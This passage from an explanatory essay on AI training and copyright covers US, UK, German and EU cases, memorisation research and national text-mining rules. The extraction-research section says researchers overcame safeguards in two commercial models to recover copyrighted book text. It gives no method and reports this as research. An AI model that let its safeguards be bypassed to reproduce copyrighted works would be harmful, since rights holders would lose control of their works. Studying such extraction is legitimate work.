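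So the theory is plausible but largely unproved. The evidence is strongest that generated works are reaching the market in large numbers, and weakest on whether authors lose income because of training on copyrighted works rather than because of AI in general.

### The case before Judge Stein

The next big test is *In re OpenAI*, which combines about a dozen lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss a claim over ChatGPT's output, citing two examples based on the work of George R.R. Martin, who wrote the *Game of Thrones* novels, according to Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*. That claim does not depend on dilution, because it alleges that the output itself copies protected expression.

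On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI reported finding 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in every 830,000 chats, while the news organisations counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, damages for 10.8 million articles would be $8.1 billion. The total would be lower if many articles were unregistered or the court treated each newspaper issue as one work.

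If ChatGPT almost never repeats an article, as OpenAI's count suggests, the publishers need to show another kind of harm, such as dilution. Chhabria thought news was especially vulnerable to dilution because readers mainly want a clear and accurate account of events. The theory would thus give the most help to news articles, where much of what readers want is fact, which copyright doesn't protect. Chatbots also often get the latest news by fetching web pages when a user asks a question, not from training. The Copyright Office treated that as a separate use that can replace the original article directly. A claim based on that replacement would be simpler than one based on dilution.

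On 6 November Stein admitted 56 briefs from outside groups. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the main ones. For the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance argues that a market for training licences already exists and that its loss is a recognised harm. This argument avoids the difficulty of proving dilution, but to accept it Stein would have to reject Chhabria's point about circularity. On OpenAI's side, the Computer and Communications Industry Association calls training one of "the most clearly transformative uses" that a court has considered, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Transformative purpose is the developers' strongest argument, and even Chhabria agreed with them that training is transformative.

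Two briefs that support neither side may be more useful to Stein. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. This view would let him rule for OpenAI on training and still protect publishers from chatbots that repeat their articles. In the other brief, Sag argues that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible, and that licences companies buy for access or to avoid a lawsuit do not prove that a wider market exists. He has written separately that he agrees with most of the Justice Department's statement, and OpenAI quoted his brief and 19 others on its website.

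Replies were due on the day Stein admitted the briefs, and his decision was still pending when Hendrix reported on 11 November. In a brief dated 29 October, Sag counted only two rulings on whether training a language model on books is fair use, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Third Circuit's decision against Ross concerned a search tool. *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, had named *Concord v. Anthropic*, a music publishers' suit with a July hearing, as the only case likely to bring another ruling in 2026.

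Stein will have more evidence than Chhabria had. PPC Land reports that web traffic figures and revenue comparisons are redacted in the public versions of the September filings. If those figures show that readers left the news sites for ChatGPT, Stein will still have to decide whether they left because OpenAI trained on the articles or because ChatGPT looks up the news.

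## Getty v. Stability AI and GEMA v. OpenAI: is a trained model a copy?

The American judges in the cases against Anthropic and Meta asked whether a developer may copy books to train a model. They did not have to decide whether the finished model is itself a copy of those books. If a model's weights are a copy of a song, anyone who stores them on a server, not just the developer, makes another copy, and a website that offers them for download distributes the song.

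Two European courts ruled on this question in November 2025. On 4 November, the English High Court held that Stable Diffusion, the image generator Li used in the Beijing case, was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. On 11 November, a Munich court held that two of OpenAI's language models contained copies of German song lyrics.

### What remained of Getty's claim

Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video, sued Stability AI, a company incorporated in England, for taking millions of pictures from Getty's websites to train Stable Diffusion. For the purposes of the case, Stability admitted that one of the datasets it used listed about 12.3 million Getty items.

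Getty abandoned its main claim, that the training infringed copyright, shortly before closing arguments because it had found no evidence that the training took place in Britain. British copyright law covers only copying in the United Kingdom, and copying elsewhere falls under local law. Stability had stored the images and trained the model on computers it rented from Amazon outside Britain, so it did not matter that Stability was a British company. Getty has since refiled its American lawsuit in California, according to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025).

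Getty also dropped its claim over the model's images. Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls it remarkable that a case meant to define the boundaries of AI and copyright in Britain ended without a finding on training.

Two disputes remained. The first was about trade marks, because some generated pictures carried garbled versions of the watermarks that Getty prints across its previews. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that a few of these infringed Getty's trade marks, but called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". The second dispute was over whether the model itself was an infringing copy of Getty's works.

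### What counts as an infringing copy

Under sections 22 and 23 of the British Act, a person can infringe copyright by importing or distributing an "article" that is an infringing copy, even if somebody else made it. The person must know or have reason to believe that the copy is infringing. Section 27(3) extends this to articles made abroad, if making them in Britain "would have constituted an infringement". For example, if a printer overseas prints 10,000 pirated novels, British law does not cover the printing, but it can stop a wholesaler from importing the books.

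Getty argued that the weights fitted these words. It said that training had required copying its photographs and that each round had altered the weights, so making the weights in Britain would have infringed its copyright. Getty did not allege that the weights contained any of its pictures, and said it did not need to.

In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Smith agreed with Getty on one point, rejecting Stability's argument that an "article" must be a physical object. Parliament was thinking of floppy disks and magnetic tape in 1988, but the Act covers storage "in any medium", which she read to include cloud storage. A downloaded file can therefore be an infringing copy.

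But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. She relied on *Sony v. Ball*, a 2004 case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's data. An article can therefore be an infringing copy very briefly, but it must hold the work at some point. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's photographs, although Amazon's computers had. She dismissed the copyright claim and awarded no additional damages.

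### Free to import

Smith also made findings in case she was wrong about the law. She found that people in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, and that Stability knew its training images came from the web without the owners' consent. She would have treated the downloads as imports. The copyright claim failed only because she held that the weights were not a copy.

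A developer who trained the same model in Manchester would risk a lawsuit over every photograph, since Britain's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. The developer can avoid that risk under British law by training the model in Virginia and then sending it to Manchester, but the photographers lose just as much. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to train abroad, and it protects British photographers only when companies train in Britain.

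Getty's reading would also have had odd results. If a furniture maker in another country photocopied a book of designs without permission, learned a technique from it and built a chair that copied nothing in the book, then on a literal reading a British shop could not import the chair, because making it involved an unlawful copy. Requiring the article itself to be a copy avoids this result, and Parliament can legislate if it wants to control products made using copies.

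Smith was less persuasive about the purpose of the rule. Getty's lawyer had stressed the danger that people would copy abroad and import the benefits. Smith answered that Parliament could not have meant to cover a model that was not an infringing copy, which assumes the point in dispute. Section 27(3) exists because Parliament did not want foreign copying to undercut British rights. A chair depends very little on the photocopied book, but Stable Diffusion could not produce any images without its training images.

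Even if Getty had won, its theory would have covered companies that release their weights for anyone to download, but not those that keep the weights on foreign servers and charge for access, as the largest AI companies usually do. Stability also ran the model as an online service from servers outside Britain. Getty accepted that this did not import the model, because customers received pictures and never the weights.

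### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, brought a narrower and better-documented case. It sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, among them Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Rolf Zuckowski's birthday song "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". ChatGPT had given users much of the lyrics in response to simple requests.

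OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular works, and that their weights reflect only what the models learned from the training data as a whole. It added that the user who asks for the lyrics, not OpenAI, makes the copy.

The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments in *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025). It found the lyrics too long and complex for their match with the models' answers to be a coincidence, and concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the words. European law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", so the judges thought it irrelevant that the weights express a song as a set of probabilities. A work can be fixed in a form that people need a machine to perceive, as on a compact disc. The judges also held that the European exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because memorising a song is not analysis.

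They also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because it had chosen the training data and the users' requests had been simple. GEMA won an injunction, a right to information about how OpenAI had used the lyrics and what it had earned, and damages, with the amount still to be set. It lost a separate claim that garbled lyrics had harmed the songwriters' reputations.

The British and European wording is similar. Section 17 of the British Act defines copying to include "storing the work in any medium by electronic means", which could describe a memorised lyric quite well. The cases differed mainly in their evidence. GEMA could point to nine particular songs, while Getty did not identify any photograph that Stable Diffusion had memorised. Smith noted that the experts agreed the model can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data, but stressed that nobody had shown this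 for Getty's pictures.

The same Munich court later ruled for GEMA against Suno, the music generator, over six compositions. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings, which discard some detail but remain copies, and that this "directly contradicted" the Getty ruling. That slightly overstates the conflict, given what Getty had conceded. But Smith described the weights as the product of patterns and did not consider whether a very detailed pattern might amount to the work itself.

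The judges in the Suno case also dealt with training abroad. They held that the German law on collecting societies gave them jurisdiction over copying in the United States, spent about 30 pages on American fair use, and found that the training infringed. Suno had collected the songs by getting round YouTube's restrictions on downloading. Judging foreign training under foreign law is a possible answer to the odd result in *Getty*. English courts can sometimes do the same, since the UK Supreme Court held in *Lucasfilm v. Ainsworth* (2011) that English judges may hear a claim for infringing a foreign copyright, but Getty chose to bring its American claim in the United States.

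### How numbers can hold a text

A language model contains weights that its developer adjusted in training, not a folder of songs. Each appearance of a passage in the training data pushes the weights towards predicting its next word. Other texts usually push the weights in different directions, so the model learns general patterns of which words tend to follow others. But if a passage appears many times and other texts don't counteract it enough, the probability of each next word in it rises towards 100%, and a model that keeps choosing the most likely token will recite it. The passage isn't stored in a separate place, because the weights that produce it also help produce other text.

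Researchers can measure this without generating any text. They take a stretch of a book, give the model the opening 50 tokens, and read off the probability it assigns to each of the next 50. The chance of getting the whole continuation exactly right is the product of those probabilities:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

The chance of reproducing a passage exactly falls sharply with small drops in the probability of each token. For a passage of 50 tokens, which is somewhat under 40 English words, the chance is about 60% if the model gives each correct token a 99% probability. It is about one in 200 at 90%, and roughly one in a quadrillion at 50%. An even chance requires an average of about 98.6% per token. A model that has only learned to write like an author will not come close to that, because a sentence can nearly always continue in several reasonable ways.

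*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. The effect of repetition helps to explain why memorisation varies so much between works. A famous novel appears on the web in pirated copies, study guides, fan pages and quotations, while an obscure one may appear once.

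The size comparison that helped Stability in London is weak evidence on whether a model has memorised particular works. Stability's expert pointed out that a dataset used in training took up about 220 terabytes and the early weights only 3.44 gigabytes, so the model could not have stored every image. He was right, but 3.44 gigabytes could hold about 34,000 compressed photographs of 100 kilobytes each. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data. It found 109 near-copies, about 0.03% of the images most likely to be memorised. Song lyrics take up far less space than a photograph, perhaps two kilobytes, so arguments from size hardly apply to them.

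### What researchers have extracted

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied the 50-token test to whole books. They needed open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal all the probabilities. Most of the 17 models they tested had not memorised most of the 50 books, in whole or in part.

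There were exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing 50-token passages that together covered 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The figure was 4.4% for Llama 1 65B, a model of similar size that Meta had released about a year and a half earlier and trained on roughly a tenth as much text. Llama 3.1 70B's figure for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, for whom the lawsuit against Meta is named, was 0.13%. The same model also wrote out nearly all of the first Harry Potter book when given only its opening words.

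Commercial systems have memorised books too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four that were on sale in 2025. They recovered nearly word for word 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers first had to overcome safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, which ordinary readers would not do. The percentages are not comparable with the Llama figures, because the 2026 test counted long stretches of matching text and the earlier one calculated probabilities passage by passage. A low score is also weak evidence that a book is absent from a model, since refusals may have prevented its extraction.

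Going by these results, whether a model "contains" its training data depends on the model and the book, so a court would have to consider each one separately. An author whose novel is rarely quoted may have no claim over the weights. Memorisation claims are therefore strongest for famous works that appear all over the web, and the owners of these works often have the least to fear from AI. Market dilution, the theory Chhabria favoured, would most help the least-known authors.

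### Does the copy exist before anyone asks for it?

A model can reproduce exact training content when prompted, even though it does not store text as a hard drive does (Verfassungsblog, 2025). For example, nobody can open the weights of GPT-4o and read the lyrics of "Atemlos"; they appear only when someone prompts the model.

In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper argue that the copy is in the model all along. They define a model as having memorised part of a work it was trained on when a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that particular work can be reconstructed from the model. The model is then, they say, a copy of that part under the US Copyright Act. The Act defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed", and it is enough that people can perceive the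 work with the help of a machine. Congress chose that language to overturn the piano roll decision, and people need a machine to perceive a song encoded in weights just as they do for one punched into a paper roll.

Their argument also explains where the words come from. A user who types a song's title supplies half a dozen words and gets back several hundred in the right order. The rest did not come from the user and could not have appeared by chance, so the information must have been in the weights. The prompt selects a text much as the buttons on a jukebox select a record.

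The most serious reply is that a language model assigns some probability to every possible sequence of words. In that sense it can produce any novel, including one that nobody has written yet, and it would be absurd to call the model a copy of them all. So a model can't count as a copy just because it can produce the text. The law would need a threshold for how likely a passage must be to appear, whether one in two, one in a thousand or one in a billion, and no statute sets one. The case for calling the model a copy is also weaker when the prompt is longer, because a user who types in 50 tokens of a book to get the next 50 already had the book.

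This reply works for passages near the borderline, but not for the clear cases. If a model gave each token of an unfamiliar passage a probability of 10%, the chance of 50 correct tokens in a row would be one in 10 to the power of 50. By contrast, Llama 3.1 70B will produce many Harry Potter passages on the first or second try. Courts also apply vague thresholds elsewhere in copyright, such as whether someone has taken a "substantial part" of a work, which no statute defines either. On the evidence so far, Cooper and Grimmelmann seem right that a thoroughly memorised work is in the model.

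Treating a trained model as a copy makes it hard to choose a remedy. British and American courts can order an infringer to hand over or destroy infringing copies, but no one can remove a single song from a model's weights the way a publisher can pulp one book. Developers can retrain the model without the song, which is expensive, or try to adjust it so that the song no longer comes out, which may leave traces. They can also filter the answers. On the Munich court's reasoning, a perfect filter would end the infringement in the answers but leave the copy in the weights, so a company could be liable for a copy that no customer will ever see. A warehouse of pirated books likewise infringes copyright even if the door is locked. But the copyright owner loses little from a copy that nobody can reach, so judges should be slow to order the destruction of a model that millions of people use for other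 things.

### One song in London and Munich

Suppose a developer in Oregon trains a model on a large collection of lyrics without permission. The collection includes "The Last Ferry", a 300-word song that appears on hundreds of websites. The model outputs the full lyrics whenever someone asks for them.

| Event | London | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model in Oregon | Outside British copyright law, though a claim under American law may be possible | Infringes if American law does not excuse it and the court follows its Suno ruling |
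| A customer downloads the weights | Probably an import of an infringing copy, if the developer had reason to know | Infringes, because the weights contain the song |
| The developer keeps the weights on a server abroad and sells access | Imports nothing | Offering the model may infringe, under the Suno ruling |
| A user asks for the words and gets them | Probably infringes, but Getty dropped this claim before a ruling | Infringes, and the developer is responsible |

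In London, the songwriter could use the reasoning in *Getty* against the developer over the download. Smith held that a model is not an infringing copy if it has never stored the work. Here the song is in the weights, so the songwriter would only have to persuade a judge that memorisation counts as storage.

Suppose the same writer has a second song in the training data that appears on one website and that the model cannot reproduce. The developer copied both songs in the same way. In both cities, the writer has a claim over the weights for "The Last Ferry" but not for the other song, because strangers had posted the words of "The Last Ferry" online more often.

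### The appeals

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. She said in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025) that the meaning of "infringing copy" was a novel question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and that it could affect software in general. She refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark findings. She also dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned, but insisted that the order record how they ended so that nobody could later say the court had ruled on them.

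Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal is limited, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. It can settle whether a model must store a work to be an infringing copy, but not whether training in Britain would be lawful.

In Germany, OpenAI had said by the end of December 2025 that it intended to appeal, according to Mills & Reeve. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges of the EU's highest court but does not bind them, gave his opinion in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's Gemini chatbot. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), says that he advised the judges to refuse the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had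 trained on the publisher's articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses training anyway, including the status of the trained model, and concludes that training involves reproducing works, though he described his views on these hypothetical matters as sometimes only provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they will not decide in this case whether weights can be a copy under EU law, but a German court hearing OpenAI's appeal could refer that question to them.

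## LAION and the European opt-out: training rules written by legislatures

The Munich judges refused OpenAI the European exception for text and data mining because memorising a song is not analysis. The exception, which the European Union adopted in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, is the main European rule for training that memorises nothing. A developer in Hamburg can therefore start from a statute about copying works to analyse them, while one in San Francisco has to predict how a judge will weigh the four factors of fair use.

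### Two exceptions, and one way to refuse

Articles 3 and 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive both allow copying for text and data mining, and neither requires payment. The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for getting information, such as patterns and correlations, from digital material.

Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research, and the owner cannot prevent this, even by contract. Article 4 lets everyone else, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. An owner who puts a work on the web should reserve the right in a machine-readable way. A newspaper publisher can therefore stop a company from mining its articles,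 but not a university that has lawful access and is doing scientific research.

### One watermarked photograph

In April 2023, the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in a dataset for training image generators, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He asked LAION, the Hamburg non-profit that had compiled the dataset, to remove them. LAION replied that it had no copies of his photographs, only links to files on the public web.

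The finished dataset, LAION-5B, lists 5.85 billion links with a text description of each picture, but LAION had copied the pictures to make it. Pesch (2025), a law professor's commentary that includes a translation of the judgment, describes the steps. In the second half of 2021, LAION took links and captions from an existing cross-section of the web, downloaded each picture, used software to check whether the caption matched, and kept the links that passed. One of the pictures was Kneschke's, which LAION had downloaded from a stock agency's website as a free, watermarked preview. Since at least January 2021, the agency's terms, on a separate page, had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site, including to download or scrape its content.

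Kneschke sued over that one download, and the Hamburg Regional Court ruled against him on 27 September 2024. It found that LAION had copied his picture and could not rely on the separate exception for temporary copies, because it had sought out the files deliberately and had programmed any deletion itself. But the court held that the German version of Article 3 covered the copying. The judges reasoned that compiling a dataset may not produce any discoveries, but researchers often have to collect data before they can learn from it. They also found that LAION's purpose was not commercial because it gave the dataset away, even if companies later trained on it.

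Kneschke also argued that a company had paid for the dataset and had staff in important positions at LAION. German law denies the research exception to an organization if a company has both a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The claimant has to prove this, and the judges found Kneschke's allegation of influence insufficient.

The research exception settled the case, but the judges also discussed the German version of Article 4, which commercial developers need. Kneschke had said that legislators in 2019 never had generative AI in mind. The judges answered that AI models had changed a great deal since then, but the way people gathered the data had not. They added that the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which implies that Article 4 applies to them. The judges also considered the danger that generated pictures would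 compete with his. They distinguished compiling a dataset from training a model on it and from using the model to make pictures. Nobody compiling a dataset can foresee what the model will produce, so they did not think the prospect of competition could make compiling it unlawful.

The judges did think the agency had probably reserved its rights, and that Kneschke could rely on this. The agency did not have to write its terms with the new law in mind, and a ban covering every picture on the site was clear enough. It was less obvious that a sentence in ordinary English was machine-readable, but the judges leaned towards saying it was, provided that software of the time could understand it. They thought it would be contradictory to let companies use the exception to build models that understand text but not expect them to use such models to read a reservation.

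### The appeal

Kneschke lost again on 10 December 2025. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court agreed that LAION could use the research exception, and this time the general exception also covered the copying, because the judges found no effective opt-out. According to Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, a law firm's summary, they required an opt-out that could be "interpreted by machines", not merely detected by them, and Kneschke had not shown that the agency's terms met this standard in 2021. The ruling covered only the steps before training. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

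The first court's point about contradiction is persuasive for a company that crawls the web today, when a chatbot can read a page of terms and report whether it forbids mining. It is weaker for LAION, which went straight to each picture's address and would have had to find and interpret the terms of a huge number of websites, in many languages, with the software of 2021. On both courts' reasoning, the same sentence could have no effect one year and be binding a few years later, without the owner changing a word. The defence of this result is that courts usually judge conduct by what was possible at the time, and that a reservation gives little warning if the copier's software cannot act on it.

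### Silence, foresight and free datasets

Under Article 4, an owner who does nothing has in effect agreed to the copying. This reverses the ordinary rule that a stranger must ask before copying a photograph. It is also in tension with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids countries from making copyright depend on formalities. The usual answer is that an owner who never opts out keeps the copyright and loses only the power to stop one kind of copying.

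The best defence of counting silence as permission is that a developer cannot find the owners of billions of pictures, many of which have no name attached, and most owners lose little from the analysis of any one work. If every owner had to agree first, only companies that could make deals with large archives could train models. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, calls the opt-out a compromise between requiring a licence for everything and allowing unrestricted mining, and adds that copyright still applies to whatever the trained system produces.

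But the work of objecting falls on the people with the least reason to expect it. Suppose Marta, a wedding photographer, has 5,000 pictures on her website. In about an hour, she can add a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid. She has to name each AI company's crawler and add new ones as they appear, or block all crawlers and disappear from search results. The file covers only her own site, not the copies that couples and venues have posted elsewhere. It also has no effect on models already trained on her pictures. Biga accepts that an opt-out works only with clear criteria and standard formats, and the Hamburg rulings show that owners did not have these in 2021.

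The second odd result is that an owner may have to guard against uses nobody has invented yet. The agency's terms were online more than a year and a half before the release of Stable Diffusion, whose developer trained it on parts of LAION-5B. The Regional Court excused LAION partly because nobody could foresee what people would do with the dataset. But an owner who wanted to keep her work out of it had to object in advance, though she couldn't foresee those uses either.

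This rule is less harsh because an owner can object to mining in general. The Regional Court thought the agency's terms were clear even though they did not mention AI. Under the appeal ruling, however, the owner must also object in a form that machines can interpret at the time. The law could make this easier by naming one format that always counts.

A non-profit can lawfully copy pictures over their owners' objections, and companies can profit from the result. *Copyright exceptions and fair use defences for AI training*, a post on the European copyright blog The IPKat, argues that developers could rely on the research exception "inappropriately", because the directive lets research bodies work with companies and courts may read "research organisation" broadly.

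The complaint is strongest where a company pays for a dataset that it could not have compiled itself. The damage is limited in LAION's case because LAION published links, not pictures, so a company that wants to train on Kneschke's photograph has to download it again. If the company makes that new copy in the EU for commercial purposes, it must rely on Article 4 and respect an opt-out, because LAION's research status protects only LAION's download. The company does get LAION's work of checking billions of captions for free, but Kneschke does not own that work. A research body that handed over the pictures themselves would be much harder to defend.

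### The AI Act's duties, wherever the training took place

Under Article 4, owners must find out for themselves whether somebody has ignored their opt-out. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, they have had to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including detecting opt-outs with "state-of-the-art" technology. They must also publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for this summary includes the main datasets and a list of the web domains that supplied the most material. Marta could learn from the summary that a model had been trained on LAION-5B, but her small site would probably not be listed.

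The preamble to the Act says that these duties apply to anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the training took place. This looks like a response to *Getty*, where Stability could train abroad and offer the finished model in Britain. But João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, says in MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), "that's simply not how copyright law works". If a company trains in Virginia, Article 4 and its opt-out do not apply. He thinks the preamble causes more confusion than clarity.

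One odd result of the EU's AI Act is that a company could train a model lawfully in the United States, over a French photographer's objections, and still breach its duties by offering the model in Paris. Defenders of this result argue that product rules normally work this way: a toy made in Ohio must meet European safety standards before a shop in Paris can sell it. On that view, the Act sets a condition for entering the market and does not make the American copying unlawful. A stronger objection is that the Act's articles refer to EU copyright law, which contains no duty to respect an opt-out when the copying takes place in Virginia.

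The Act also gives the photographer no claim. The Commission enforces it and, since August 2026, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to the copyright owners.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

*Like Company v. Google* will be the first generative AI case that the EU's highest court rules on. The publisher relies on a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

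Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges that Article 4 generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that this permission covers only lawfully accessed works, so a developer may not collect text from obvious pirate sites. Publishers can also opt out. If the judges agreed, the lawfulness of training in Europe would depend on the source of the files, a rule people often wrongly attribute to Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

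Most of Advocate General Szpunar's advice concerns answers that Gemini composes from articles it has just fetched from the web. He thinks such an answer may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026). It may also infringe if it follows the article's way of telling the story so closely that the user no longer needs to read the original, though anyone remains free to repeat the facts. He considers the chatbot's provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible steps to prevent it.

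He also rejected Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles on the open web has implicitly agreed to this. If the judges follow him, a publisher's silence will count as permission to train on an article but not to reuse it in an answer. That distinction is defensible, because an answer can replace a particular article and training usually does not.

Like Company would probably lose anyway. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's example, an article about a singer who wanted to keep freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and reported the views of critics, none of which was in the article. Szpunar thought the example did not appear to infringe. A chatbot that invents details about a publisher's story may hurt the publisher more than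 one that copies it, but the press publishers' right does not cover that harm.

In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with a company like Google, but he says no competition authority has found that they can. A right to refuse is of little use to a site that depends on the same company for its visitors. *Comment of the European Copyright Society*, a paper by European copyright scholars, warns that a rash ruling could push Europe into a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service and creators still neither give real consent nor get a fair share of the money.

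### How other countries have chosen

Japan has no opt-out, so nobody has to check whether a rightsholder has objected. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use a work as far as necessary, provided the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example. The argument for this rule is that copyright exists to control the enjoyment of works, and calculating statistics from a photograph does not involve enjoying it.

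The article does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner. The standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. So a photographer who sells a database of her pictures as training data can stop a developer from copying it for free, but a photographer who never wants an AI company to have her pictures may not be able to stop the copying. Judge Bibas took nearly the opposite view when he ruled against Ross, counting harm to a market for training data that Thomson Reuters might never have entered.

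In Singapore, the Copyright Act 2021 lets anyone, including a company, copy works for computational data analysis, and voids any contract term that forbids this. The agency's ban on bots would therefore be no obstacle. Whoever copies must have lawful access, so an owner can still charge for access. This rule avoids the question of what counts as a machine-readable reservation, but it means a photographer cannot sell a cheap subscription that excludes analysis and a more expensive one that allows it. It also gives her a reason to put her free pictures behind a paywall, so that people who used to look at them for free would have to pay. Singapore defends the rule on the ground that a developer who has paid to see a work should not have to pay again to analyse it.

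In December 2025 an Indian government committee suggested a compulsory licence, under which developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed and owners could not refuse. Once a developer earned money from its model, it would pay a share of its revenue to a central body, which would distribute the money. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, dissented and preferred a text and data mining exception. The licence would remove the oddest feature of the European rule, that an owner who does not object gets nothing. But authors who would never have agreed to training would have to accept a small payment, and developers would pay for works that competitors can use for free in Japan.

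Australia has kept the ordinary rule that silence does not count as permission, so owners can still refuse or set a price. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had raised the idea of a mining exception, but the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled one out in October 2025. The rule has the same gap that *Getty* exposed in Britain, because a company can train a model in Tokyo and sell access to it in Sydney. The government argues that an exception would have given away owners' bargaining power before a licensing market could develop.

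Since 2014 Britain has allowed mining only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed following Europe with an exception for commercial mining, subject to an opt-out, along with more transparency from developers. In the online survey, 88% of respondents wanted developers to need a licence in every case and only 3% chose the government's option. In its March 2026 report, the same one that proposed ending the protection of computer-generated works, the government no longer favoured the exception and proposed no replacement. For now Britain has much the same result as Australia.

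The table shows roughly what each design would mean for Marta, with her 5,000 pictures, and for a developer that wants to train on two billion. The figures are invented and are based on a licence price of one cent a picture, an Indian royalty of 1% of the developer's $1 billion annual revenue, and a fund that pays the same for every picture.

| Design | Marta | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | An hour's work to opt out, and no payment if she doesn't | No fee, but must find and obey the opt-outs |
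| Japan | No payment and usually no way to refuse | No fee |
| Singapore | Whatever she charges for entry | The entry fee, once |
| India (proposed) | About $25 a year, and no way to refuse | $10 million a year |
| Australia, and Britain for now | $50 if the developer buys a licence, nothing if it trains abroad | $20 million, or the cost of training abroad |

Marta would get little under every design, because the money is divided among two billion pictures. At a dollar a picture she would get $5,000, but the developer would owe $2 billion and would probably go to Japan. A right to refuse may therefore matter more to her than the money. Of the designs in the table, only those of Europe, Australia and Britain give her that right for pictures she shows openly.

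### Paying without asking

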